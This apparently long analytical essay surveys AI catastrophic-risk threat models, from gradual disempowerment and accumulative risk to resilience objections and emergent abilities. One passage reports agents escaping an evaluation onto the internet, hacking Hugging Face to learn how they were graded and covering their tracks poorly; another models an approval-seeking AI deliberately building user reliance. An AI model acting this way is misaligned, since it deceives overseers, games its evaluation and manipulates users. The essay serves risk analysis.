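Competition may force firms to hand decisions to AI even if they would prefer to keep people in charge. AI can work without rest, and a company can copy a good AI worker by paying for more computing, whereas training a person takes years. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire. Governments face similar pressure from rival states, for example to let AI make military decisions because it is faster.

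How strong this pressure is depends on the size of AI's advantage. Suppose firms run by AI start with 1% of a market, and the ratio of their sales to those of other firms grows by 5% a year. They would reach half the market in about 94 years, or in about 25 if the ratio grew by 20% a year. A small advantage therefore gives people decades longer to change the law than a large one. The process could be much faster than this, because the other firms can switch to AI instead of slowly losing customers. It could also stop early if customers or courts insisted that a person be responsible, as they may in medicine and law.

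Wages may give little warning that workers are losing bargaining power. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, inspired by economic simulations, AI takes over tasks until none are left. Wages rise at first because people concentrate on the remaining tasks, which AI makes more valuable, but they collapse before the last task is automated. If a government waited for wages to fall before acting, workers would already have lost most of their bargaining power.

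### What 1.5 million conversations show

Most evidence for gradual disempowerment is historical or theoretical, but in *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of a related problem in how people use AI. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 to see whether a conversation could give a person false beliefs about reality, replace their moral judgments with the AI's, or lead them to act in ways that didn't fit their values.

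Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. An AI might, for example, confirm a user's belief that relatives and intelligence services were conspiring against them. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 with this severe risk. Moderate or severe risks of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

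This mostly measured potential harm, because a transcript seldom shows what someone did afterwards. The researchers found signs in 0.048% of conversations that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs, and signs in 0.018% that they had acted out of line with their values. Some users had sent messages that the AI wrote and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Many others may have felt the same regret but never returned to say so.

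Language models did the classifying, and false alarms can distort rates this low, as with Angell and colleagues' judge. Over 95% of the models' ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is fairly easy to achieve on a four-level scale. The broad differences between subjects are more reliable than the exact rates.

Conversations with moderate or severe risks got more thumbs-up ratings than average, and they became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the kinds of people who gave feedback may have changed. If developers train models on users' approval, they could reinforce the behaviour that worries the researchers.

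Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models how this could happen. Let e be the share of a person's actions that follow an AI's advice. After each round of use it becomes

(1 − d)e + g(1 − e),

where g is how much the advice builds reliance and d is how much reliance fades. If both stay constant, e settles at g/(g + d). With a g of 2% and a d of 1%, the person ends up following the advice two-thirds of the time, however little they relied on it at first. An AI that maximises approval in each round may gain by building reliance if the relationship lasts long enough. In one worked example, this never pays in sessions of 15 rounds, but it does in sessions of 16. A test based on short conversations could therefore miss it, though clearing the AI's memory often enough removes the incentive.

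None of this shows that society is losing control of its institutions. Sharma and colleagues studied individuals in single conversations, and they describe the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues as more permanent and structural. They suggest the two could be linked, because people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams do better work but the AI has distorted the values behind it without anyone noticing, a growing share of the economy could reflect values that nobody chose. To test this, researchers would have to follow organisations over years and compare their decisions, not just their employees' chats.

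### Could people keep control without being needed?

"Gradual Disempowerment" assumes that people who aren't needed will eventually lose their influence. But pensioners do little paid work, and in many democracies they vote in large numbers and governments are afraid to cut their pensions. Norway has had large oil revenues since the 1970s and is still a democracy. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and that Norway was democratic before it found oil and still needs its citizens to staff its hospitals and army. Both cases show that rights can survive when a state depends less on people in one way, but no state has yet stopped depending on its people in nearly every way.

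People might also use AI to protect themselves. A loyal AI adviser could explain a complicated law to a voter, or warn a union that its members were about to lose their bargaining power. This would help most while people still had power to use. Once an employer no longer needs its workers, an adviser can tell them that a strike would fail, but it can't restore their bargaining power. The adviser also has to be loyal, and one trained to win its user's approval might tell them not to worry when they should.

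A harder objection is that people will own the AI. If machines do all the work, the profits go to shareholders, which creates extreme inequality among people but doesn't disempower humanity. Kulveit and colleagues accept that power might be concentrated this way, but they think much of it could pass to AI systems whose work is too fast and complex for owners to oversee. Owners could still keep control without understanding the work. The owner of a shipping company may not understand how its AI plans routes, but can still order it to pay a dividend or sell the ships. Owners would lose control only if they also couldn't tell whether the AI had followed such orders, or if courts and police stopped enforcing their rights. The step from most people losing influence to everyone losing it is therefore the weakest in the argument. The earlier steps could still cause enormous harm, since a few thousand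 owners who control everything may treat everyone else very badly.

Only some of the abilities required for gradual disempowerment exist today. AI can already write songs and essays, give advice that people follow, and do a growing share of freelance projects. Kulveit and colleagues assume that it will become more competitive than people in almost every role, but give no date. This general argument doesn't meet even the looser definition of an expected-capability threat model. A version about a single sector, with a measured trend and a date, could meet it much sooner. For example, if AI were on course to do most of a tax authority's work by 2029, one could already ask what would happen when the authority's staff could no longer stop an illegal order by refusing to process it.

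Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how far the process has gone by tracking labour's and AI's shares of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much money it spends without supervision. These figures would show a change in who makes decisions even while wages were rising, but only if companies recorded whether employees had made each decision or merely approved it.

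## Whether ordinary failures can add up to a catastrophe

A threat model can describe each failure accurately and still be wrong that the failures would add up to a catastrophe. Familiar abilities tend to cause familiar harms, such as fraud, outages and lost jobs, which societies have long experience of absorbing and repairing. The best-known version of this objection is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025.

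### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI, like electricity, to change society profoundly but slowly enough for people to respond. AI does harm only when someone uses it, and people can intervene at many points between a new ability and a harm. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or fraud, so training models to refuse won't stop much phishing. But a phishing attack still has to get past a spam filter, a browser that blocks malicious sites and an employee who has had some training. Engineers developed these defences against human swindlers and can adapt them to AI. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop a bioterrorist from buying materials than from asking a chatbot questions.

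They expect accidents to follow old patterns too. Companies in many industries, from steamboats to meatpacking, competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the costs. In self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo leads the market, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. Organisations also try new systems on minor jobs before trusting them with major ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would switch it off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

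This is a good reply to stories in which an AI takes its instructions absurdly literally, but a weaker one to worries about faults that don't show up in minor jobs, such as very rare errors or errors that do serious harm only when many systems make them at once.

Since prevention will sometimes fail, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, which they define, following Marchant and Stevens, as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". Some of their proposals would help however AI develops, such as protecting the free press, hiring technical experts into government, making companies report incidents and encouraging defenders to adopt AI. They also favor releasing open models and dividing authority among several regulators, so that no single failure could do too much damage. They admit that these two measures could make a superintelligence harder to control.

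The Knight First Amendment Institute essay leaves military AI out of its analysis, so its objection doesn't cover nuclear command. The objection is weakest for monocultures, because the essay accepts that an AI agent in control of almost every consumer device could cause a catastrophic loss of data. The essay also acknowledges that regulators have been slow to act on social media, where it is hard to prove what caused a harm. It calls slower harms, such as growing inequality and mass surveillance, extremely serious but "unlikely to be existential".

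### How the objection changed in 2026

In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They now think it plausible that AI will upset the balance between attack and defence in cybersecurity.

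But they also think such incidents support one of their main predictions, that trouble will become visible before it becomes disastrous. The agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks, and the public reacted fiercely. This is reasonable evidence that some warnings come early, but an agent that hid its tracks well would not appear in the record. A warning also helps only if people notice it and act in time, and OpenAI took weeks to notice the Medicare breach.

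In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience "the most neglected component" of society's defences against AI and say that it must become central. They see institutions as an important source of stability but say they need serious reform. On this view, societies can absorb the harms if they become more resilient. Narayanan and Kapoor had already called their position "as much a prescription as a prediction" in a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. The threat models describe what could happen if governments don't build this resilience.

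AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also rejects the prediction. It disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without aligning it. Speed matters a great deal to the objection because slow adoption gives institutions time to deal with one kind of harm before the next arrives.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes how harms could build up faster than society deals with them. Kasirzadeh calls a risk decisive if the catastrophe is one abrupt event, such as a superintelligence turning on humanity. A risk is accumulative if many smaller disruptions interact and gradually weaken society, until a trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to climate change, in which each emission of greenhouse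 gas seems minor.

Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a story set in 2040. Fake media have made public debate almost impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch nearly everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Distrust makes it hard to restore order, AI systems make more mistakes because conditions are changing fast, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

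The story shows clearly how one harm can make another worse, but it is weak evidence for the hypothesis. In Kasirzadeh's theory, a modest disturbance can bring down a weakened society, but an attack on the grids of three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy one. The story also includes private laboratories that use AI to make deadlier pathogens with little expertise, and no test has shown that AI makes this possible. As written, the story isn't a threat model that needs only expected capabilities, although a version with fewer elements could be.

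Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by pointing out that the modern world is far more interconnected. COVID-19, for example, quickly disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But the pandemic also counts against the hypothesis, since most of those economies and supply chains recovered within a few years, and the same connections carried vaccines around the world. Interconnection spreads both damage and help, and we can't tell from the pandemic which effect would be larger in a worse crisis.

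Narayanan and Kapoor say their emphasis on slow, systemic harms roughly matches Kasirzadeh's concept of accumulative risk. However, they think Kasirzadeh relies too much on attackers, and they don't expect such harms to become existential. They therefore disagree with Kasirzadeh mainly about whether a weakened society has a point of no return.

### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

A small shock can cause a large disaster if it hits something fragile. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, borrow a formula from the study of natural disasters:

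risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

A hazard is an external source of danger, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is a weakness that makes people likely to be harmed by it, such as badly built houses. Exposure is how much the hazard and the weakness overlap, such as how many of those houses are in the earthquake zone. If any of the three is zero, there is no risk.

When hospitals use a faulty AI model, the hazard is the fault, exposure is the number of hospitals that use the model, and vulnerability is how badly a hospital copes without it. If the fault stays the same but three times as many hospitals use the model, and each becomes twice as likely to close when it fails, the risk is six times as high, but tests of the model would show no change.

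Liu and colleagues criticise research on existential risk for concentrating on hazards, because past civilisations often declined slowly through complex interactions. They call such endings "boring apocalypses". They also sort vulnerabilities by how they arise. Some come from omission, such as having no plan for a known danger. Others come from negligence, such as centralised power grids that nobody has made robust. A few are intentional. For example, intelligence agencies may keep software flaws secret to use against rivals, which leaves their own country's systems open to the same attacks.

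The formula is more useful as a checklist than as a calculation, because nobody can measure its three quantities for a whole civilisation. It also holds them fixed, but a disaster can make people more vulnerable to the next one.

### AI as a risk factor for other disasters

AI could contribute to a catastrophe that has another immediate cause. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses Toby Ord's term "risk factor" for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might not itself threaten humanity's survival but could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

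Several proposed routes to catastrophe start from AI that already exists or is clearly on its way. In one, recommendation systems on social media spread false claims about vaccines, fewer people get vaccinated, and the next pandemic kills more people as a result. In another, competition over AI raises tension between nuclear states and takes money and attention away from other dangers. In a third, disinformation delays action on climate change. None of these routes requires a new capability, so they fit the strict definition of an expected-capability threat model well.

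The size of the effect is much less clear. Suppose, for illustration, that pandemics, nuclear war and climate change together have a 4% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. If AI raises that chance by a quarter, it adds one percentage point. But AI could also lower the risk, for instance by speeding up vaccine development. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen deliberately leave out most of the benefits and don't estimate the net effect, so it remains unclear whether AI raises or lowers the risk overall.

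Their evidence is strongest on pandemics. Misinformation spread widely on social media during COVID-19, although people would have spread some of it without algorithms. Some other predictions about false information have proved inaccurate. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2025 that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however careful their operators are. He called these accidents "normal" because they come from how the system is built, not because they are frequent.

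A system has complex interactions when its parts can affect one another in sequences that nobody planned and that operators can't see or understand at the time. It is tightly coupled when each step quickly leads to the next, usually in a fixed order, and operators have few chances to pause, improvise or substitute one part for another. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely harms the others. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so engineers can usually foresee how it will fail. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled.

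Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. The pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped, and a relief valve opened as it should but then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it was shut. They thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Each fault was fairly minor, but together they misled trained operators for more than two hours.

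Delegating work to AI can increase both properties. If one agent acts on another's output, an error can spread along routes that nobody has mapped. If agents act without waiting for a person, they remove the delay in which someone might have noticed the error. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* gives the example of a highly optimised global supply chain, in which a minor disruption could set off rapid failures throughout. Adding safeguards doesn't always help, because each one is another part that can fail or mislead, as the light at Three Mile Island did.

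Perrow's critics point to air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which are complex and tightly coupled but have good safety records thanks to constant training and a habit of reporting small errors. Perrow's theory is also hard to test, since a long safe period doesn't refute a claim that an accident will come eventually. Even an inevitable accident may be limited in scale. The Three Mile Island accident destroyed a reactor, but investigators could not identify any deaths it caused. The theory therefore supports the claim that complex AI systems will have serious accidents, but a catastrophe also requires the damage to outlast people's efforts to repair it.

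### A simple model of damage and repair

Kasirzadeh writes that researchers still need to build and validate models of how such harms interact. A very simple model, with numbers that are all illustrative, can at least show what the disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor depends on.

Let D be the share of essential services that are out of action. Each week, a share a of the working services fail, and people repair a share r of the failed ones. The situation is stable when failures equal repairs:

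a × (1 − D) = r × D, which gives D = a / (a + r).

If 4.5% of working services fail each week and people repair half of the failed ones, D, the share of services out of action, settles at about 8%. Doubling the failure rate raises that stable level to about 15%. If a shock knocks out 60% of services, only about 10% are still out of action four weeks later. D returns to the same level however large the shock is. This is the resilience objection in mathematical form, and it is correct as long as the damage doesn't slow repairs.

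In a real disaster, it often does. A crew that wants to mend a power line needs fuel for its trucks and a phone network to tell it where to go. Suppose that each repair needs two other services to be working. If failures are spread at random, the chance that both are working is (1 − D)², so the share of failed services that people repair each week falls from r to r × (1 − D)². Failures now equal repairs when

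a = r × D × (1 − D).

This equation usually has two solutions. D normally settles at the lower one. If D rises above the higher one, services fail faster than people can repair them, until none are left. The table keeps r at 50%.

| Working services that fail each week | Normal share out of action | Point of no return | Shock needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 10% | 90% | 80 points |
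| 8% | 20% | 80% | 60 points |
| 10.5% | 30% | 70% | 40 points |
| 12% | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| More than 12.5% | None | None | Everything fails without a shock |

A society in the first row would recover from a shock that knocked out an extra 30% of services, but the same shock would destroy a society in the fourth row. This is Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, in which nothing dramatic happens, but as ordinary failures become more common, the largest shock that society can survive gets smaller.

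The timing of shocks also matters. In the third row, a 25-point shock raises the share out of action from 30% to 55%, and society recovers. It recovers again if a second shock of the same size comes a year later. But if both shocks come in the same week, the share reaches 80%, which is past the point of no return. The total damage from the two shocks is the same in both cases, so a yearly count of incidents would not show the difference.

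The model also suggests that slowing recovery is a warning sign. Society repairs about 36% of any small extra disruption within a week in the first row, but only about 6% in the fourth. It would therefore be worrying if hospitals or power companies took longer and longer to recover from outages that were no larger than before.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that each repair needs two other services. If each repair needs only one, the point of no return disappears, and D settles at a/r from any starting point short of total failure. The point of no return also disappears from every row of the table if people can always repair at least 15% of failed services a week, perhaps because some crews have their own generators, fuel and radios. For this reason, grid operators already keep some power stations that can start without outside electricity. Such relatively cheap preparations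 could matter more than a large reduction in the number of AI failures, which supports Kapoor and colleagues' emphasis on resilience.

The model leaves out how people respond. They would probably switch off an AI that kept causing failures, which would lower a, and countries that escaped the damage could send help. But attackers might deliberately strike during a crisis, and a company that had replaced its engineers with AI might have nobody to send. Nobody has measured a, r or how they depend on D for a modern society, so the model can't show how close any country is to a point of no return, or whether one exists.

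### How bad each pathway could get

A disaster can be graded as severe but recoverable, catastrophic, or existential. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* gives several million deaths as an example of a catastrophe, which is a useful rough threshold for the middle grade. Each grade below is a judgement of the worst outcome that a pathway could plausibly reach, regardless of how likely that outcome is.

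| Pathway | Worst plausible outcome | Support for that grade |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors in mass use | Severe but recoverable | Experiments have measured failure rates; the amount of harm is only argued |
| Cheap, skilled cyberattacks | Catastrophic | Experiments show the skill, and past attacks did severe damage; lasting loss of services is only argued |
| Many systems failing together | Catastrophic | Past outages were severe but recoverable; anything worse is only argued |
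| A pandemic that AI helps someone start | Catastrophic, possibly existential | Past pandemics killed tens of millions; AI's contribution is only argued |
| A nuclear war that AI helps start | Catastrophic, possibly existential | History includes false alarms, and models escalated in simulations; the rest is argued |
| Many harms that weaken society together | Catastrophic, possibly existential | Past civilisations declined slowly; AI's role and the point of no return are only argued |
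| A coup that relies on AI | Existential if the regime is permanent | Refusals have stopped past coups; permanence is only argued |
| Gradual disempowerment | Existential | Only argued |

Independent errors get the lowest grade because unaffected people and organisations can help those affected. A single error that kills millions belongs to another pathway, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war.

For cyberattacks and joint failures, the grade depends on how long services stay down. The CrowdStrike outage lasted days for most organisations, and a society with food in its shops and fuel in its generators can survive that. If electricity failed across a continent for several months, many people would probably run out of water, food and medicine. An outage that long would require an attack or fault that destroyed equipment that takes months to replace, or that kept recurring faster than engineers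 could fix it. Neither would require better hacking than tests have already shown, but it isn't clear that today's attackers, even with AI, could do either to well-defended grids.

Pandemics and nuclear wars can kill millions before anyone starts on repairs, so they can be catastrophic without a long accumulation of harm. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point out that a nuclear war could cause a "nuclear winter", with widespread famine and possibly extinction. Whether people would die out or eventually recover depends on climate, farming and the survivors, and very little on AI. The Black Death gives some reason to expect recovery, since it killed at least a third of Europe's people in a few years and European society survived. But medieval villages grew most of their own food, while modern cities depend on deliveries from far away.

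Gradual disempowerment doesn't fit the damage-and-repair model well. People lose the power to demand repairs, but the electricity stays on, the shops stay full, and D would be close to zero. A society could therefore look very resilient by every ordinary measure while its people were losing their influence. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals to protect the free press and fair labour markets would help against this if governments adopted them while still dependent on their citizens' work.

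## The evidence for and against sudden new abilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described abrupt jumps in performance between smaller and larger models. These jumps are the main reason to expect AI to gain a dangerous ability that nobody foresaw. Sceptics have responded with three claims that people often conflate: that the apparent jumps come from how researchers score their tests, that language models have no abilities beyond following examples and instructions, and that researchers can forecast AI's overall progress. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a model could improve smoothly and still learn to reason, and average progress could be easy to forecast even if particular skills arrived without warning.

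### Jumps that come from the scoring

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes the best-known case that apparent jumps in ability result from how tests are scored. A test of addition usually gives a model one point if every digit is right and nothing otherwise. An answer with one wrong digit scores the same as gibberish, so a model can improve for a long time before its score rises.

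Suppose a model's loss falls smoothly with its size S, measured in parameters, as (c/S)ᵏ, where c and k are constants. Its chance of getting one token right is then

p = exp(−(c/S)ᵏ),

which also rises smoothly. If the answer has n tokens and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is pⁿ, while the expected number of wrong tokens is n × (1 − p). As the model grows, the number of wrong tokens declines gradually. But pⁿ stays close to zero for a long stretch and then shoots up, as the graphs of emergent abilities do.

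The same arithmetic applies to any task with many steps. The table shows a task with 50.

| Accuracy on each step | Average number of steps right | Chance that all 50 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 0.001% |
| 90% | 45 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 7.7% |
| 99% | 49.5 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 49.95 | 95% |

On a task that requires 50 correct steps, raising a model's accuracy on each step from 90% to 99% increases the average number of correct steps by a tenth, but increases the chance of completing the task more than a hundredfold. Small tests exaggerate this jump. A tester who gives the 90% model 100 such tasks has a 60% chance of seeing no successes, and may well conclude that the model lacks the ability.

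Multiple-choice tests can show a sudden jump even when the task doesn't involve a series of steps. If the probability a model gives to the right one of two options rises from 45% to 55%, its mark on that question goes from zero to one. Its Brier score, which is the squared gap between that probability and 1, falls only from 0.30 to 0.20 (lower is better).

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation by having GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. The share of fully correct answers seemed to jump as the models got larger. When the researchers instead counted wrong tokens in the same answers, performance improved steadily with size. When they asked many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance on the original all-or-nothing score.

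The researchers then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that produced many of the reports of emergence. Those reports involved only 4 of its 39 preferred metrics, and two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for over 92% of them. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, a continuous metric. The researchers could also produce jumps by changing the metric. A simple network that compresses and rebuilds pictures got steadily better as it grew, but it seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when they counted only pictures rebuilt to within a fixed error.

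Selection may explain some of the other cases. Researchers could look for a jump in nearly 90,000 combinations of 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, and a few of these will probably show one by chance.

This is strong evidence that scoring can produce an apparent jump and did produce many of the famous ones, but not that every jump has this cause. The paper allows that language models may have emergent abilities. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Schaeffer went further and said of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". Even if abilities improve smoothly, seeing it coming would require somebody to think of the relevant skill in advance, find a score that rises gradually, and keep testing models on it.

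### When only full success counts

In many real tasks, only full success counts. An intruder who completes 31 of the 32 steps needed to take over a network doesn't control it. A rise from 0.5% to 61% in the chance of completing every step is therefore a large and sudden change for everyone affected, even if accuracy on each step rose smoothly. The gradual score is useful only as a warning to people who track it.

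That warning may also be imprecise. Suppose a forecaster expects the next model to get 98% of steps right, give or take one percentage point. Even that small uncertainty puts the chance of completing all 50 steps anywhere from 22% to 61%. The formula can also be too pessimistic, because an agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes can finish a task after several wrong steps.

The first full takeover of The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's 32-step network, would have been much less surprising to someone who had tracked the number of steps completed than to someone who had counted full takeovers. Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* explains that every model before Claude Mythos Preview and its contemporaries had zero full takeovers, which gives no trend to extend. But Claude Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 of the 32 steps in the best of its ten attempts, and Mythos Preview's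 average number of steps was only slightly above the earlier trend.

### Jumps that remain under gentler scoring

Some jumps remain when researchers change how they score the models. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested versions of models saved at different points in training on two large multiple-choice exams. It scored them by accuracy, the probability they gave to the right answer, and the Brier score. By all three measures, the models began to improve only once training loss had dropped below a threshold.

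A developer who knows the threshold can use a scaling law to estimate when a future model will cross it, so this kind of jump is partly predictable. But the developer can find the threshold only by looking at a model that has already crossed it, which is impossible for an ability that no model has yet shown.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also accepts the criticism of all-or-nothing scores and uses continuous measurements instead, but it still reports discontinuous changes.

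In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the clearest account of what such a change involves. They used Pythia, a family of small language models whose developers saved many versions during training. For each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, they had ten models that differed in their random starting point. One test was to continue a repeated sequence, which requires looking back to see what came next the first time.

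All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this. At some smaller sizes, some models learned it and others never did. Models of the same size learned it at very different points in training, though larger models learned it earlier on average. Within a single training run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose abruptly between one saved version and the next. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain this jump, because probability can register gradual improvement.

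The jump seems to come from changes in attention, the mechanism by which a model uses information from earlier parts of a text. It coincided with several of the model's attention heads learning which parts to use. Copying the attention patterns of the 16 most important heads from just after the jump into the version from just before it recovered most of the missing performance.

An artificial task suggests why the learning is so abrupt. The model had to predict whether the sum of three bits out of 16 was odd or even, without being told which three. Any two of those bits predict the answer no better than chance, so the model's predictions barely improve until its attention covers all three. When the researchers nudged the model's attention towards the right bits, it learned smoothly and almost at once.

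These results can be consistent with smooth scaling. If 20% of models of one size learn a skill, 50% of the next size and 90% of the size after that, the average over many models rises gradually, even though each model either has the skill or lacks it. Berti and colleagues describe this combination of gradual averages and sharp differences between training runs. A company that can afford to train its largest model only once sees only one of the possible outcomes. If a slightly smaller model lacks the skill, the reason may be chance and not its size.

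The evidence comes from tiny models and very basic skills, and luck mattered less as models grew. Leading models may learn nearly all such skills reliably. Luck could still matter for skills that a leading model can only just learn, but nobody has trained ten copies of a leading model to find out.

### Do models only follow examples?

Another objection is that the supposed new abilities aren't new. *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2024) tested about 20 models from the GPT, T5, Falcon and LLaMA families, with up to 175 billion parameters, in more than 1,000 experiments. The 22 tasks included many on which others had reported emergence.

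Lu and colleagues suspected that most reported emergent abilities came from in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt. They also suspected that instruction tuning, in which developers train a model further on requests paired with good answers, uses the same mechanism. They therefore tested models without instruction tuning and gave them no examples. In these tests, nearly all the emergent abilities disappeared, and Lu and colleagues attributed the few that remained to memory and knowledge of grammar. Instruction-tuned models without examples tended to succeed on the same tasks as untuned models with examples, which supports the idea of a shared mechanism.

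They concluded that the reported abilities come from a combination of in-context learning, memory and linguistic knowledge, and they found this reassuring about existential threats. The experiment supports the first conclusion fairly well for models of that generation. It distinguishes between learning a task from a prompt and doing it unaided, which earlier studies had treated as the same ability.

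But the conditions were also unfavourable to the models. An untuned model continues whatever text it gets, so it may follow an exam question with another exam question. Its failure may show only that the prompt didn't make the task clear. A skill that needs three examples is still a capability, since giving examples is part of setting a model up well, and an attacker will provide them.

The objection is harder to maintain for newer models. Since late 2024, developers have trained reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct results. Berti and colleagues treat these models' abilities separately because the models combine this training with search at the time of use to solve problems in many steps. Lu and colleagues tested no such models, so their results are weak evidence about what this training can produce.

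The two Astra models that took over the AI Security Institute's hardest network worked out their attacks for themselves. If they were still only "following instructions" because they had been told to take over the network, then the phrase covers almost anything a skilled employee does. Saying that models only follow instructions would then imply no useful limit on what they can do.

### Forecasting from computation

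The claim that researchers can forecast overall progress has better support. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022, it predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on most of a set of programming problems, this time from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. Its technical report (2023) gives the relation as

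−(average of log r) = a × C⁻ᵇ,

where r is the model's success rate on a problem, C is the computation used in training, and a and b are constants.

Taking the logarithm has the same effect here as using the gentler scores of Schaeffer and colleagues. If a problem needs n correct steps, r equals pⁿ, so log r equals n × log p. This turns the sudden curve back into a gradual one that a forecaster can extend. OpenAI's success is good evidence that this can work for a familiar skill when the developer uses nearly the same training method at every model size. It provides little evidence about what happens when the method changes.

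### Predicting when a skill will arrive

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) predicted the kind of random timing that Baherwani and colleagues found, for a similar skill in small models. Howe trained 30 tiny language models that were identical except for their random seed. Between steps 5,650 and 7,400 of training, each model learned induction, the skill of spotting that a sequence has occurred before and copying what followed.

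Before a model learns induction, it usually develops a simpler component, an attention head that looks at the previous token. Once this head became strong enough, Howe predicted that induction would follow 825 to 1,125 steps later. The typical lead time was about 15% of the training steps up to the event. Howe then fixed the rule and applied it to 20 new runs, half with a wider model and half with a different artificial language, and it was right for 19. A rule based on the model's loss was equally good at predicting the order in which runs would learn induction, but it gave only about 50 steps' notice, by which time the skill was already appearing.

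Howe also tried to make the rule fail. In a language where the simpler component was useful for its own sake, the rule raised a false alarm on all ten models that had no way to learn induction. The false alarms disappeared when Howe also required an early change in behaviour. The fixed delay between the warning and induction no longer held when the learning rate or batch size changed, so Howe replaced it with a proportion. Induction appears at about 1.19 times the step of the first reliable warning, so a warning at step 10,000 predicts induction at around step 11,900.

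These tests were unusually careful because their rules were fixed before the data existed. They show that a skill that appears abruptly can have detectable signs beforehand. But to find those signs, Howe had to know both the skill and the component that comes before it. Researchers have no such component to watch for a skill as complex as planning a cyberattack, and they can't look for the precursor of an ability that nobody has thought of.

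### Changes of pace

Even a good forecast of average progress can fail if the pace changes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the pace had changed by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Researchers fitted each curve to early data and scored it by how well it predicted later models, mainly over the following six months.

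Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures: a general index that combines many benchmarks, an index of mathematics tests, and METR's time horizon. Two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models had made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

The fourth measure, a programming test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their training on such conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared, so an acceleration could have gone unnoticed. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Abilities that are harder to check may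 not have sped up as much.

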